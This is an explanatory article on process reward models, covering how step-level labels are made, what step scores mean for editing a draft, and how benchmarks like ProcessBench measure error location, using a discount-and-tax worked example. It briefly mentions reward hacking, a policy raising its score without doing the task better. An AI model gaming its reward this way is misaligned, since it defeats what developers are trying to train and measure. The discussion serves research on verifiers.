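# Process reward models, and whether a language model can learn to edit its work from step-level feedback

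## What is a process reward model, and what would it mean to edit with one?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. The solution is usually reasoning written out by a language model. Researchers developed both kinds of model for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a careful reader can find the line that went wrong. Step scoring has since spread to other fields, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also covers code, robotics and software agents.

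Most of this work uses step scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train the model that writes them. The scores might also guide editing. If a verifier (any model or program that judges a solution or a step) marks line 3 as wrong, the language model could fix that line. It is much less clear whether language models can learn to do this, and whether training on step scores teaches it.

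### How a policy writes, and how a reward changes it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

In reinforcement learning, a system improves through trial and reward, and the policy is the part that picks the next action. Here the policy is the language model. What counts as an action is partly the researcher's choice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats each token as an action, chosen based on the prompt and all earlier tokens. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each step as an action, so its policy maps the problem and the steps so far to a next step. By convention, a step is usually a line or a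 paragraph. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned their model to start each step on a new line, solely so that a program could separate the steps.

A policy samples its output, so it can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Each try is called a rollout, as is each continuation of a partial solution. The prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far.

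Take a small problem. A coat costs $80. A shop cuts the price by 25%, then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay? One rollout reads:

1. 25% of 80 is 20.
2. 80 − 20 = 60.
3. Tax is 10% of 80, which is 8.
4. The price is 68.

Tax applies to the reduced price, so step 3 should calculate 10% of 60, which is 6, and the answer should be 66. Step 4 adds 60 and 8 correctly, and its result is wrong only because the 8 from step 3 is wrong.

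A reward is a number for how well a rollout did. The simplest is the outcome reward: 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, 0 if it doesn't. The coat draft gets 0. Training then adjusts the policy so that rewarded text becomes more probable. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, write the basic update as

$$\pi' \leftarrow \pi + \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\pi \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

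Here *x* is the problem, *y* is a rollout, and *r* is its reward. The gradient is the direction that makes *y* more probable, α sets the size of each update, and 𝔼 is the average over problems and rollouts.

In practice, people first subtract the average reward of all the rollouts on the same problem from each rollout's reward, and call the difference the advantage. Say the policy tries the coat problem four times and reaches 66 once. The average reward is 0.25, so the good rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The update discourages every token of the draft that answered 68 with the same −0.25, including the correct step "25% of 80 is 20". If all four tries fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This is the usual case on hard problems. Yang and colleagues report that, on their set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of the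 groups of rollouts contained no success when training began.

### Credit assignment, and the two kinds of reward model

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure. Someone who sees only the coat draft's score of 0 can't tell which of its four steps caused the failure. A verifier that passes steps 1 and 2 and flags step 3 solves the problem for this draft.

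The difference hardly matters with four short lines, but real rollouts are longer. Zhang gives a length of around 500 tokens for a solution to a grade-school problem, and an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, a math competition. Yang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the first error in failed rollouts, and it placed more than 60% of those errors after the 50th step. If those placements are even roughly right, an outcome reward penalizes dozens of sound steps for one bad one.

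An outcome reward can also credit wrong steps. Suppose another draft takes 25% of 80 to be 22, subtracts to get 58, charges 10% tax on the full 80, and adds 58 and 8. It gets 66, the right answer, because the two errors cancel. The outcome reward is 1, so training will reinforce both errors. This also happens in practice. Uesato and colleagues cite a best earlier result on grade-school problems in which 14.0% of right-answer solutions contained at least one wrong step.

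An answer key settles the outcome reward, but there isn't always a key to hand. An ORM predicts whether a whole solution is right, so it can score an answer to a problem that nobody has solved yet. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write it as

$$r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$$

with *p* the problem, τ the full list of steps and θ the weights of the reward model. A PRM is instead

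$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$$

so its inputs are the prefix and the next step, and its output is a score for that step alone. In this form nothing that comes after step *i* enters the calculation.

It is tempting to say that an ORM outputs one number and a PRM many. That isn't quite the distinction. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds to give a verdict after every step, and what differed was the label. On the coat draft the labels would come out like this:

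| Step | ORM label | PRM label, Uesato and colleagues | PRM label, Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 25% of 80 is 20 | incorrect | correct | positive |
| 2. 80 − 20 = 60 | incorrect | correct | positive |
| 3. Tax is 10% of 80 | incorrect | incorrect | negative |
| 4. The price is 68 | incorrect | incorrect | none |

The ORM labels repeat the final verdict on every line. For the PRM, Uesato and colleagues record whether the steps so far are all correct, so everything from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first error. (Ways of producing step labels vary a lot, and some record a step's chance of leading to the right answer instead of its correctness.)

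An outcome reward model (ORM) can behave like a process reward model in practice. Uesato and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be true only of grade-school problems.

A PRM is a learned model and can be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking among the weaknesses of PRMs. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score without doing the task better. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists but carry little information, while process rewards carry more but take more work to collect and are easier to hack if badly specified.

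### What to do with a flag on step 3

Suppose the PRM is right about the coat draft. One response is to discard the draft rather than repair it. The policy writes a batch of drafts, the PRM scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the batch contains a draft that ends in 66, it should score higher than the one that ends in 68. Lightman and colleagues used only this method. They kept the policy fixed and judged a reward model by how often its top pick had the right answer.

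The flag can also serve as a reward during training. The update then rewards steps 1 and 2 and penalizes step 3, making "tax is 10% of 80" less likely after "80 − 20 = 60". This changes only the policy's weights. On the next problem, the policy receives neither a flag nor the old draft as input.

The flag can also go back to the policy as text, along with the draft and an instruction to try again. The text identifies step 3 as wrong but gives no replacement, so the policy must work out that the tax falls on 60. It must also change step 4, which a verifier that stops at the first error would not have flagged. Liu and colleagues describe one such system, StepCo, in which a PRM finds the errors in a mathematical solution and the policy is then prompted to correct them.

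This kind of editing has received less attention than the other two uses. Zheng and colleagues divide the uses of PRMs into test-time computation and reinforcement learning, and list repair under test-time computation. Liu and colleagues observe that methods that train a model to correct itself often take their reward from an answer checker, and they see a gap that reward models could fill.

### What counts as an edit

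Editing suggests going back to change earlier text, which an ordinary language model can't do. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) opens with this limitation: "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". Once a model has written "tax is 10% of 80", that text is part of the prefix for everything it generates next. The model can therefore edit only by writing a new version or by announcing that it retracts the earlier text.

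In a rewrite, the policy reads the finished draft in its prompt and writes a new solution. Even if only steps 3 and 4 need to change, the policy usually regenerates steps 1 and 2 token by token, and it can introduce errors into them.

In an announced retraction, the policy withdraws a step mid-solution and carries on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the pattern as "A ⇒ B, oh I made a mistake, actually A ⇒ C". The wrong step stays in the text, followed by a disclaimer. Other systems use outside software to remove the mistake. Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to emit a reset marker after unsafe text, and the software then drops everything before the marker from the reply. The dropped text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more precise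 method, in which the model outputs the type of violation and then a marker for how many preceding tokens to delete. Both systems target harmful text rather than arithmetic errors, but a marker that deletes the last dozen tokens would work well enough for step 3 of the coat draft.

Another arrangement looks much the same from outside, but a program removes the wrong step and the policy retracts nothing. Ye and colleagues read a model's internal states for signs that it had just made an error. When a sign appeared, their program cut the last sentence and sampled again from the end of the one before. The policy got another draw from the same prefix, and accuracy on their synthetic problems went up.

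The literature calls nearly all of this self-correction. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, sort the methods by whether feedback arrives during training, during generation, or after the draft is complete. Methods that use feedback during generation are mostly outside re-ranking and guided decoding, so a model that withdraws its own step is not typical of that group. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) uses "self-correction" only for refining a response during inference, which excludes a model that has stopped making the mistake.

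For the question of editing it helps more to sort by what the policy ends up doing:

- Revision: the policy receives the finished 68 draft and writes a new one that ends in 66.
- Retraction: the policy writes "tax is 10% of 80", withdraws it, and goes on with 10% of 60.
- Avoidance: the policy never writes the bad step and reaches 66 at the first attempt.

A grader that looks only at final answers gives each of these a 1, but they are different behaviours because the policy starts from different text in each. Avoidance depends on π(*y* | *x*), what the policy writes given only the problem. Retraction depends on how it continues from a prefix whose latest step is wrong. Revision depends on what it writes given the problem, a complete faulty draft and any verdict on that draft. The same weights govern all three, so training aimed at one could well improve another, though it may not.

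Yang and colleagues have the policy compare its own failed rollout with a reference solution, find the first wrong step and write a replacement. They then fine-tune the policy on the correct prefix followed by the replacement, leaving out the error. For the coat, the training text would be steps 1 and 2 and then "tax is 10% of 60, which is 6". The policy edits a draft to produce this text, but the text doesn't show the edit, so it most directly teaches the policy to avoid errors rather than correct them. Ye and colleagues instead keep the error in the training text and follow it with its correction, so that the model has retractions to imitate.

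When step scores are used as rewards, an update can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts, so a policy that never retracts a step is never rewarded for retracting. If it does retract a step, the score may not reflect it. On a literal reading of the Uesato labels, a rollout that writes the bad tax step, retracts it and reaches 66 is incorrect from the bad step to the end. Yang and colleagues also point out that a penalty on step 3 doesn't supply a better step 3. A policy could therefore have the location of an error and still be unable to repair it.

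It is an open question what a policy learns from training on step-level signals, whether those are scores, error locations or written comments. It may get better at revising a faulty draft or at retracting a step it has just written, or it may only write fewer faulty steps. A higher score on fresh problems doesn't show which of these happened, because a policy that solves a problem correctly on its first attempt has nothing to edit.

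## How are step labels made, and what does a step score mean?

Training a PRM usually takes many thousands of solutions with a label on each step. People can label the steps, or a program can derive the labels from final answers, another model's evaluation or a formal planner. These methods don't all measure the same property, so two PRMs can give step 3 of the coat draft very different scores and both be accurate according to the kind of labels they were trained on.

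### Marking by hand

PRM800K, one of the best-known hand-labelled datasets, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues took the problems from MATH, a dataset much harder than grade-school arithmetic. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one approach.

Every step gets one of three labels: positive, negative or neutral. A negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label is less clear because Lightman and colleagues define it in two ways. In their main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. In their labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step must also make progress. Under those instructions, "let the final price be P" is neutral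 on the coat problem and "80 − 20 = 60" is positive. So even hand-made labels mix correctness with progress. When the team combined step scores into one score per solution, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which removes most of the progress requirement.

Labelling was expensive, and a PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake. The team therefore sent labellers mostly "convincing" wrong answers, which the current PRM rated highly even though they ended in the wrong answer, so it must have misjudged at least one step in each. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, uniform sampling needed roughly 2.6 times as much data as this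 kind of selection to reach the same performance.

In the main phase of data collection, labellers stopped marking a solution at its first negative step. In an earlier phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, they compared several candidate steps at each point and could write their own if every candidate was bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Lightman and colleagues chose to stop at the first error to hold down the labelling cost and to allow a clean comparison with outcome labels, since the step labels for a wrong solution then add only the location of the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, that correctness can become ambiguous after an error. For example, step 4 of the coat draft adds 60 and 8 correctly but gets the wrong price, so whether it counts as correct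 depends on what the marker thinks the step is for.

Human labels contain errors too. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and they kept slipping in test questions afterwards to catch people whose work got worse. The 75% figure was the minimum for admission and doesn't measure the error rate of the finished dataset. Pisano and Navigli (2026) therefore read too much into it when they infer, in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong.

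### Sampling continuations from each prefix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human marker with a language model and an answer key. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they estimate it as follows:

1. Sample a solution to a problem whose answer is known.
2. Cut the solution off after step *i*.
3. Have a model, the "completer", write *N* continuations from that prefix.
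4. Compare each continuation's final answer *a<sub>j</sub>* with the correct answer *a\**.
5. Turn the results into a label for step *i*.

There are two ways to do the last part:

$$\text{average label} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad \text{any-success label} = \max_{j}\, \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. Wang and colleagues call the average label soft estimation and the any-success label hard estimation. The average label estimates the value of the prefix, which is the probability that a given policy reaches the right answer from that prefix. The any-success label records only whether the policy reached the right answer at least once.

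In the coat problem, each prefix gets eight continuations. Six of the eight that start after step 2 reach 66. Only one of the eight that start after the faulty step 3 does, and it gets there by recalculating the tax. The last row of the table shows a weaker policy, which gets the tax wrong every time, even from a correct step 2.

| Prefix ends with | Step correct? | Continuations reaching 66 | Average label | Any-success label |
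|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, "80 − 20 = 60" | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 3, "tax is 10% of 80" | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 2, weaker policy | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the average label distinguishes the good step from the bad one, but the any-success rule marks both as correct. In the last row, both rules mark a correct step as wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure with eight continuations per step on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 270,000 solutions to MATH. They trained their PRM on the any-success labels, mainly for convenience, because a yes-or-no label fits into ordinary language-model training as a choice between two tokens. Verifiers trained on the average labels performed about as well.

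The resulting PRM helped both to choose among solutions and to train a model. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 candidate solutions for each of 500 MATH problems. The most common answer was right 45.4% of the time, an ORM's top candidate 45.3%, and the PRM's top candidate 47.0%. A vote weighted by PRM scores reached 48.1%. Training with the PRM as the reward raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An ORM reward raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

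On MATH, this PRM picked answers better than one trained on PRM800K, but that doesn't show that the sampled labels are cleaner than human ones. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger and that the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4, whose writing differs from that of the open models tested.

### Why sampled labels go wrong

Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check their labels. With four continuations per step, the any-success labels agreed with the hand marks 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

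A little probability explains this. If the policy recovers from a faulty step with probability *v*, the chance that at least one of *N* continuations succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - v)^N$$

When *v* = 0.125, as after the tax slip, the faulty step passes 41% of the time with four continuations, 66% with eight and more than 99.9% with 64, because each extra continuation gives the model another chance to recover. The average label instead gets closer to 0.125 as *N* grows. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their average labels moved closer to the human marks with larger *N*.

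A sound step can also get a 0 if the policy rarely finishes correctly from it. If a weak policy has a 5% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step 2, all eight continuations will fail about two times in three, and both rules then give the step a 0. More continuations would make the any-success label more likely to be correct here, but they would also mark more faulty steps as correct, so no value of *N* fixes both faults.

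A policy that corrects itself makes the false positives worse, and the better it is at this, the less useful its samples are for finding errors. A continuation may begin at "tax is 10% of 80", reject that step a line later and finish with 66. The program counts this as a success for the bad step, although the policy succeeded by rejecting it. A policy that recovers nine times in ten would give the tax error an average label of 0.9, higher than the 0.75 of the correct step before it in the table.

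*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared any-success labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Across seven models, the two matched 61% to 67% of the time, far below the 86% on GSM8K. PRM800K's harder problems probably explain part of the gap, and Lightman and colleagues may have widened it by filling the dataset with mistakes that look right. Using a bigger model to write the continuations didn't reliably make the labels more accurate.

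Their remedy, published in January 2026, adds a check before counting successes. A second language model reads each successful continuation and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being tested. If one does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the coat draft, the only success after step 3 now counts as a failure, so the any-success label for step 3 correctly becomes 0.

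This filtering leaves correct steps from which a weak policy failed to reach the right answer. To fix their labels, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and use it to rescore the training data. They replace a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a threshold, then retrain the PRM on the updated labels. They repeat this process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds.

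Cleaning up the sampled labels improved the PRM's results on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which human experts have located the first error. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a verifier finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it passes an error-free one. A PRM trained on the raw labels had an average F1 of 30.4. Filtering out self-corrections raised this to 44.3, and the rounds of relabelling raised it to 57.4. That is a large gain from the same 128,000 solutions, though GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, scored 61.9.

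In one of their examples, a solution claims that 481 is prime, when it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored the claim at 88.9 out of 100, and the final version scored it at 35.8. Relabelling carries a risk because the PRM is correcting its own training data. It works only if, when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is wrong more often than the PRM. Xie and colleagues argue that this holds once the filter has removed most of the false positives.

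Self-correction is noise if the label is meant to show whether the tax step is correct, so that label should exclude the recovery. But if the label is meant to estimate how likely this policy is to reach 66 from here, the recovery should count because it is real, and 0.125 is the right estimate.

### Judges and planners

A judge model can label each step directly, so the label doesn't depend on whether some policy finishes the problem. Pisano and Navigli describe VersaPRM, which used a judge to label steps in fields such as physics, law and economics. However, the judge's mistakes end up in the labels. A judge can also double-check sampled labels. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B combined sampled labels with a judge's, and their PRM averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.4 for the PRM of Xie and colleagues, though it was trained on more than ten times as many solutions.

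Pisano and Navigli themselves avoid both judges and sampling by changing the kind of problem. They use planning puzzles in a formal language, where a program can work out the best sequence of moves. At each state along an optimal plan, their software tries several random moves, and a planner sorts each one into a category. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is one of their eleven puzzle types and makes the categories easy to picture:

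- 0 for a move that the rules forbid, such as walking through a wall;
- 0.25 for a dead end, such as pushing a box into a corner where it can't come out;
- 0.5 for a move that the player has to undo;
- 0.75 for a valid move that isn't part of any shortest solution;
- 1 for a move that is.

These labels are exact, but they don't measure correctness or value. A dead end is a move from which no policy can succeed, so its value is zero, but it gets 0.25 because it is legal. Pisano and Navigli chose the five numbers, and another team could reasonably have spaced them differently.

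The dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 puzzles. Templates turn the moves into English, which makes the text stilted, so the main experiments mix the puzzle steps with ordinary mathematical data. Adding the puzzle steps to the Math-Shepherd labels raised a PRM's ProcessBench average from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was already strong, went from 73.5 to 73.6 after further training on the puzzle steps. Exact labels seem to help most where the existing ones are poor. They also helped outside mathematics, raising the PRM800K model's score from 27.6 to 33.5 on a benchmark that covers biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

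### Scores from a ratio of probabilities

Some methods start without step labels and look at how each step changes a model's confidence. AutoPSV, for instance, trains a verifier on final answers, then labels each step by the relative change in that verifier's confidence, as Gadetsky and colleagues describe it. On a logarithmic scale, such a change is an amount of information. If confidence in the coat draft falls from 0.75 to 0.125 at step 3, it has shrunk by a factor of six, a loss of about 2.6 bits.

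Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, also use a log-ratio, but they take it from the probabilities of the words themselves. Their method starts with two copies of a language model. One is a frozen reference, π<sub>ref</sub>. Training changes the other, π<sub>θ</sub>. For a solution *y* to a given problem, they define the outcome reward as

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

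where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training pushes this number up for right solutions and down for wrong ones. So far this is only an ORM with an unusual formula.

The step scores come from the fact that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the sum splits at any point. The part that belongs to step *t* is

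$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

with *y<sub>i</sub>* a token and *y<sub><i</sub>* everything before it. This is the implicit process reward. If the trained copy finds "tax is 10% of 80" half as probable as the reference does, the step scores β log ½. With β = 0.05, the setting that Yuan and colleagues used, that is about −0.035.

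Why should this have anything to do with the chance of success? Let *q<sub>t</sub>* be the running total of the step scores up to step *t*, and let *z* stand for a possible continuation. If the reference model writes the rest of the solution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

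The reference probabilities cancel inside the sum, and what remains adds up to 1, because π<sub>θ</sub> must continue somehow. Taking β times the logarithm of both ends gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

So the running total is an exponential average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model could continue. This kind of average gives extra weight to the best outcomes. Yuan and colleagues show that it always lies between the plain average and the maximum. It approaches the plain average (the average label) as β grows and the maximum (the any-success label) as β shrinks towards zero.

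In the coat example, suppose the learned reward is 1 point higher for a solution that ends in 66, and that the eight continuations are the only possible ones. The plain average then falls by 0.625 across step 3. At β = 0.05 the exponential average falls by only 0.09, which is much closer to the any-success score, which doesn't fall. A trained model's rewards may not differ by 1 point, so β alone doesn't determine where a real implicit PRM lies between the plain average and the any-success rule.

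The derivation guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own final reward. It holds for any two language models, even a pair that nobody has trained to recognise right answers, so training is still needed to make the final reward reflect whether an answer is correct.

That training requires complete solutions, each marked right or wrong. Some training objectives, such as DPO (direct preference optimization), need them in pairs, with one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. An ordinary cross-entropy loss, which treats the reward as a prediction that the solution is right, doesn't need pairs, and it still produced a useful PRM with a single solution per problem. In their other experiments, Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Labeling the steps of a ten-step solution by sampling would take 80 further continuations.

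On MATH, the DPO version picked correct answers 50.4% of the time, averaged over three generating models and several batch sizes. A Math-Shepherd PRM trained on the same solutions scored 47.8%. The cross-entropy version scored 48.4% with about one thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's compute. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

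An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can also try to solve the problems itself. Before training, the model solved 45.2% of a MATH test set. After DPO training, it was the best of the verifiers but solved only 25.8%.

### Scores with no labels at all

The implicit method still needs an answer key. Zheng and colleagues list several related methods that also need one, such as FreePRM, which provisionally labels steps according to whether the final answer was right. In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues removed the need for an answer key.

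Their unsupervised PRM, or uPRM, draws on what an existing language model already finds plausible. They write out a solution with a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next one, and read off the probability that the model assigns to each sign. For a first error at step *j*, the score is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the solution has no error, every sign is a plus and the first term drops out. Suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 after the four steps of the coat draft. The probability of an error at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.51. The probability of no error is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.24. Step 3 is the best guess, and the method finds it without a person or an answer key.

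When applied to one solution at a time, this method is just a judge model that outputs probabilities. Gadetsky and colleagues get better results by scoring a batch of solutions in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions that make the whole batch plausible. They had to add a correction because the batch score can become very high when every solution gets the same error position, regardless of its content, as the scoring model picks up the repeated pattern.

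On the four parts of ProcessBench, uPRM scored between 8.5 and 13.3 F1 points above the same model used as a one-at-a-time judge, with larger gains on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, the judge scored 26.6 and uPRM scored 39.8. uPRM is still much worse at finding errors than the best supervised PRMs.

uPRM did as well as the other PRMs at choosing the best of eight answers, with 60.1% right, but this test barely distinguishes between verifiers, since all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. When Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM as a training reward, it resisted reward hacking better than a PRM of the same design trained on human labels.

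The term "unsupervised" needs a small qualification, because some supervision had already shaped the training data. The solutions came from PRM800K with the labels removed, but Lightman and colleagues had chosen most of them using an answer key and a PRM trained on human marks. It would be good to test the method on solutions that nobody had selected.

### What an editor can conclude from a low score

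Suppose a policy is told to fix a low-scoring step in its draft. If the score measures correctness and the verifier is right, the step contains an error and the instruction makes sense. If the labels also include progress, a low score is harder to interpret. A low score from a PRM trained on planning data might mean that a move is illegal and needs replacing, or that it is legal but wastes time.

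An implicit score is harder to act on. It is low where training on outcomes made the text less probable, which should include errors but could also include harmless wording that is common in wrong solutions. An any-success label of 0 can mean either a fatal error or a correct step on a problem that the policy can't finish.

Value can mislead an editor in both directions. If the policy usually recovers from the tax slip, the value after the slip is high and the score doesn't flag it. This may not matter while the policy is still writing, since it will probably correct the slip. It matters a great deal in a finished draft that ends in 68, because the policy never corrected the slip and the editor needs to know about step 3.

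A policy might solve an olympiad problem only once in fifty tries. The value is then 0.02 before the policy writes anything, and it may still be 0.02 after a correct first step. If the policy rewrites this step because of its low score, it has no error to fix and may well introduce one. It would do better to use the change in value across the step, which is zero here. On the coat draft, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.125. Even a fall doesn't prove an error, because the policy may have switched to a valid method that it usually gets wrong. A different step could then improve its chances even though the current one is correct.

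## How reliably do verifiers find the faulty step?

A low score helps the policy edit its work only if it falls on the faulty step. If a PRM flags step 4 of the coat draft, the policy may redo the addition and leave the wrong tax in place. If it flags step 2, the policy may rewrite a correct line. To measure how often PRMs flag the wrong step, researchers need solutions whose first error they already know.

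### The ProcessBench test

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote to math problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). For each solution, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, and it gets no credit for choosing a neighbouring step.

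A PRM outputs a score for each step, so the tester needs a cut-off to decide which step is faulty. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the faulty one. If the steps in the coat draft score 0.96, 0.93, 0.22 and 0.35, the prediction is step 3. If no step scores below 0.5, the solution is treated as correct.

With *A* for a verifier's accuracy on each kind of solution, the F1 score is

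$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot A_{\text{faulty}} \cdot A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{faulty}} + A_{\text{sound}}}$$

A verifier that flags a step in every solution has zero accuracy on error-free ones, so its F1 is zero however many errors it locates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came close to this on the OlympiadBench problems, where it located 32.4% of the first errors but passed only 1.5% of the error-free solutions. Its F1 was 2.8, while the plain average of the two rates is 17. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had the opposite fault. It passed 99.1% of the error-free solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors, for an F1 of 4.1 and a plain average above 50.

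ProcessBench's labels come from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who had a reference solution. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, and about 30% of solutions were dropped. Even among the remaining faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time. Experts often disagree about where a hard solution first goes wrong, and ProcessBench leaves out the cases where they disagreed most, so its scores probably somewhat overstate how well verifiers find errors.

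### Errors of different kinds

ProcessBench doesn't label errors by type. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce particular flaws into correct solutions from PRM800K, such as a redundant step, a circular argument, a contradiction or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, 83,456 step labels and nine categories, one of which tests whether a verifier accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and accepted more than 92% of the alterations as valid. Planted errors may still differ from the ones models make on their own.

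The overall score combines an F1 for wrong steps with an ordinary F1, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8, while the two best models, an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 68.8. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 samples to save money. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

Many PRMs marked nearly every step as correct. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, for example, accepted 95.0% of the correct steps but flagged only 13.0% of the wrong ones. The best open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2 overall but 50.4 on redundancy, no better than guessing. The low redundancy score is less serious than it looks, because a redundant step is still correct and this PRM's training labels recorded correctness. An editor could leave such a step in and still have a valid solution.

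### Why picking good answers isn't enough

Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly judged a PRM by how well it chose among several answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team found that this test is a poor measure of how well a PRM finds errors. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. The last column shows how often each PRM picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven math benchmarks.

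| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The three verifiers rank in the opposite order in the last column and the F1 column. I wouldn't make much of the reversal, because the gaps in the last column are tiny and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The more important result is that verifiers 16 points apart in F1 were almost equally good at picking answers. The first two rows also give a clean comparison of labelling methods, since they use the same solutions. On Omni-MATH, the gap between them was much wider, 19.8 against 36.1.

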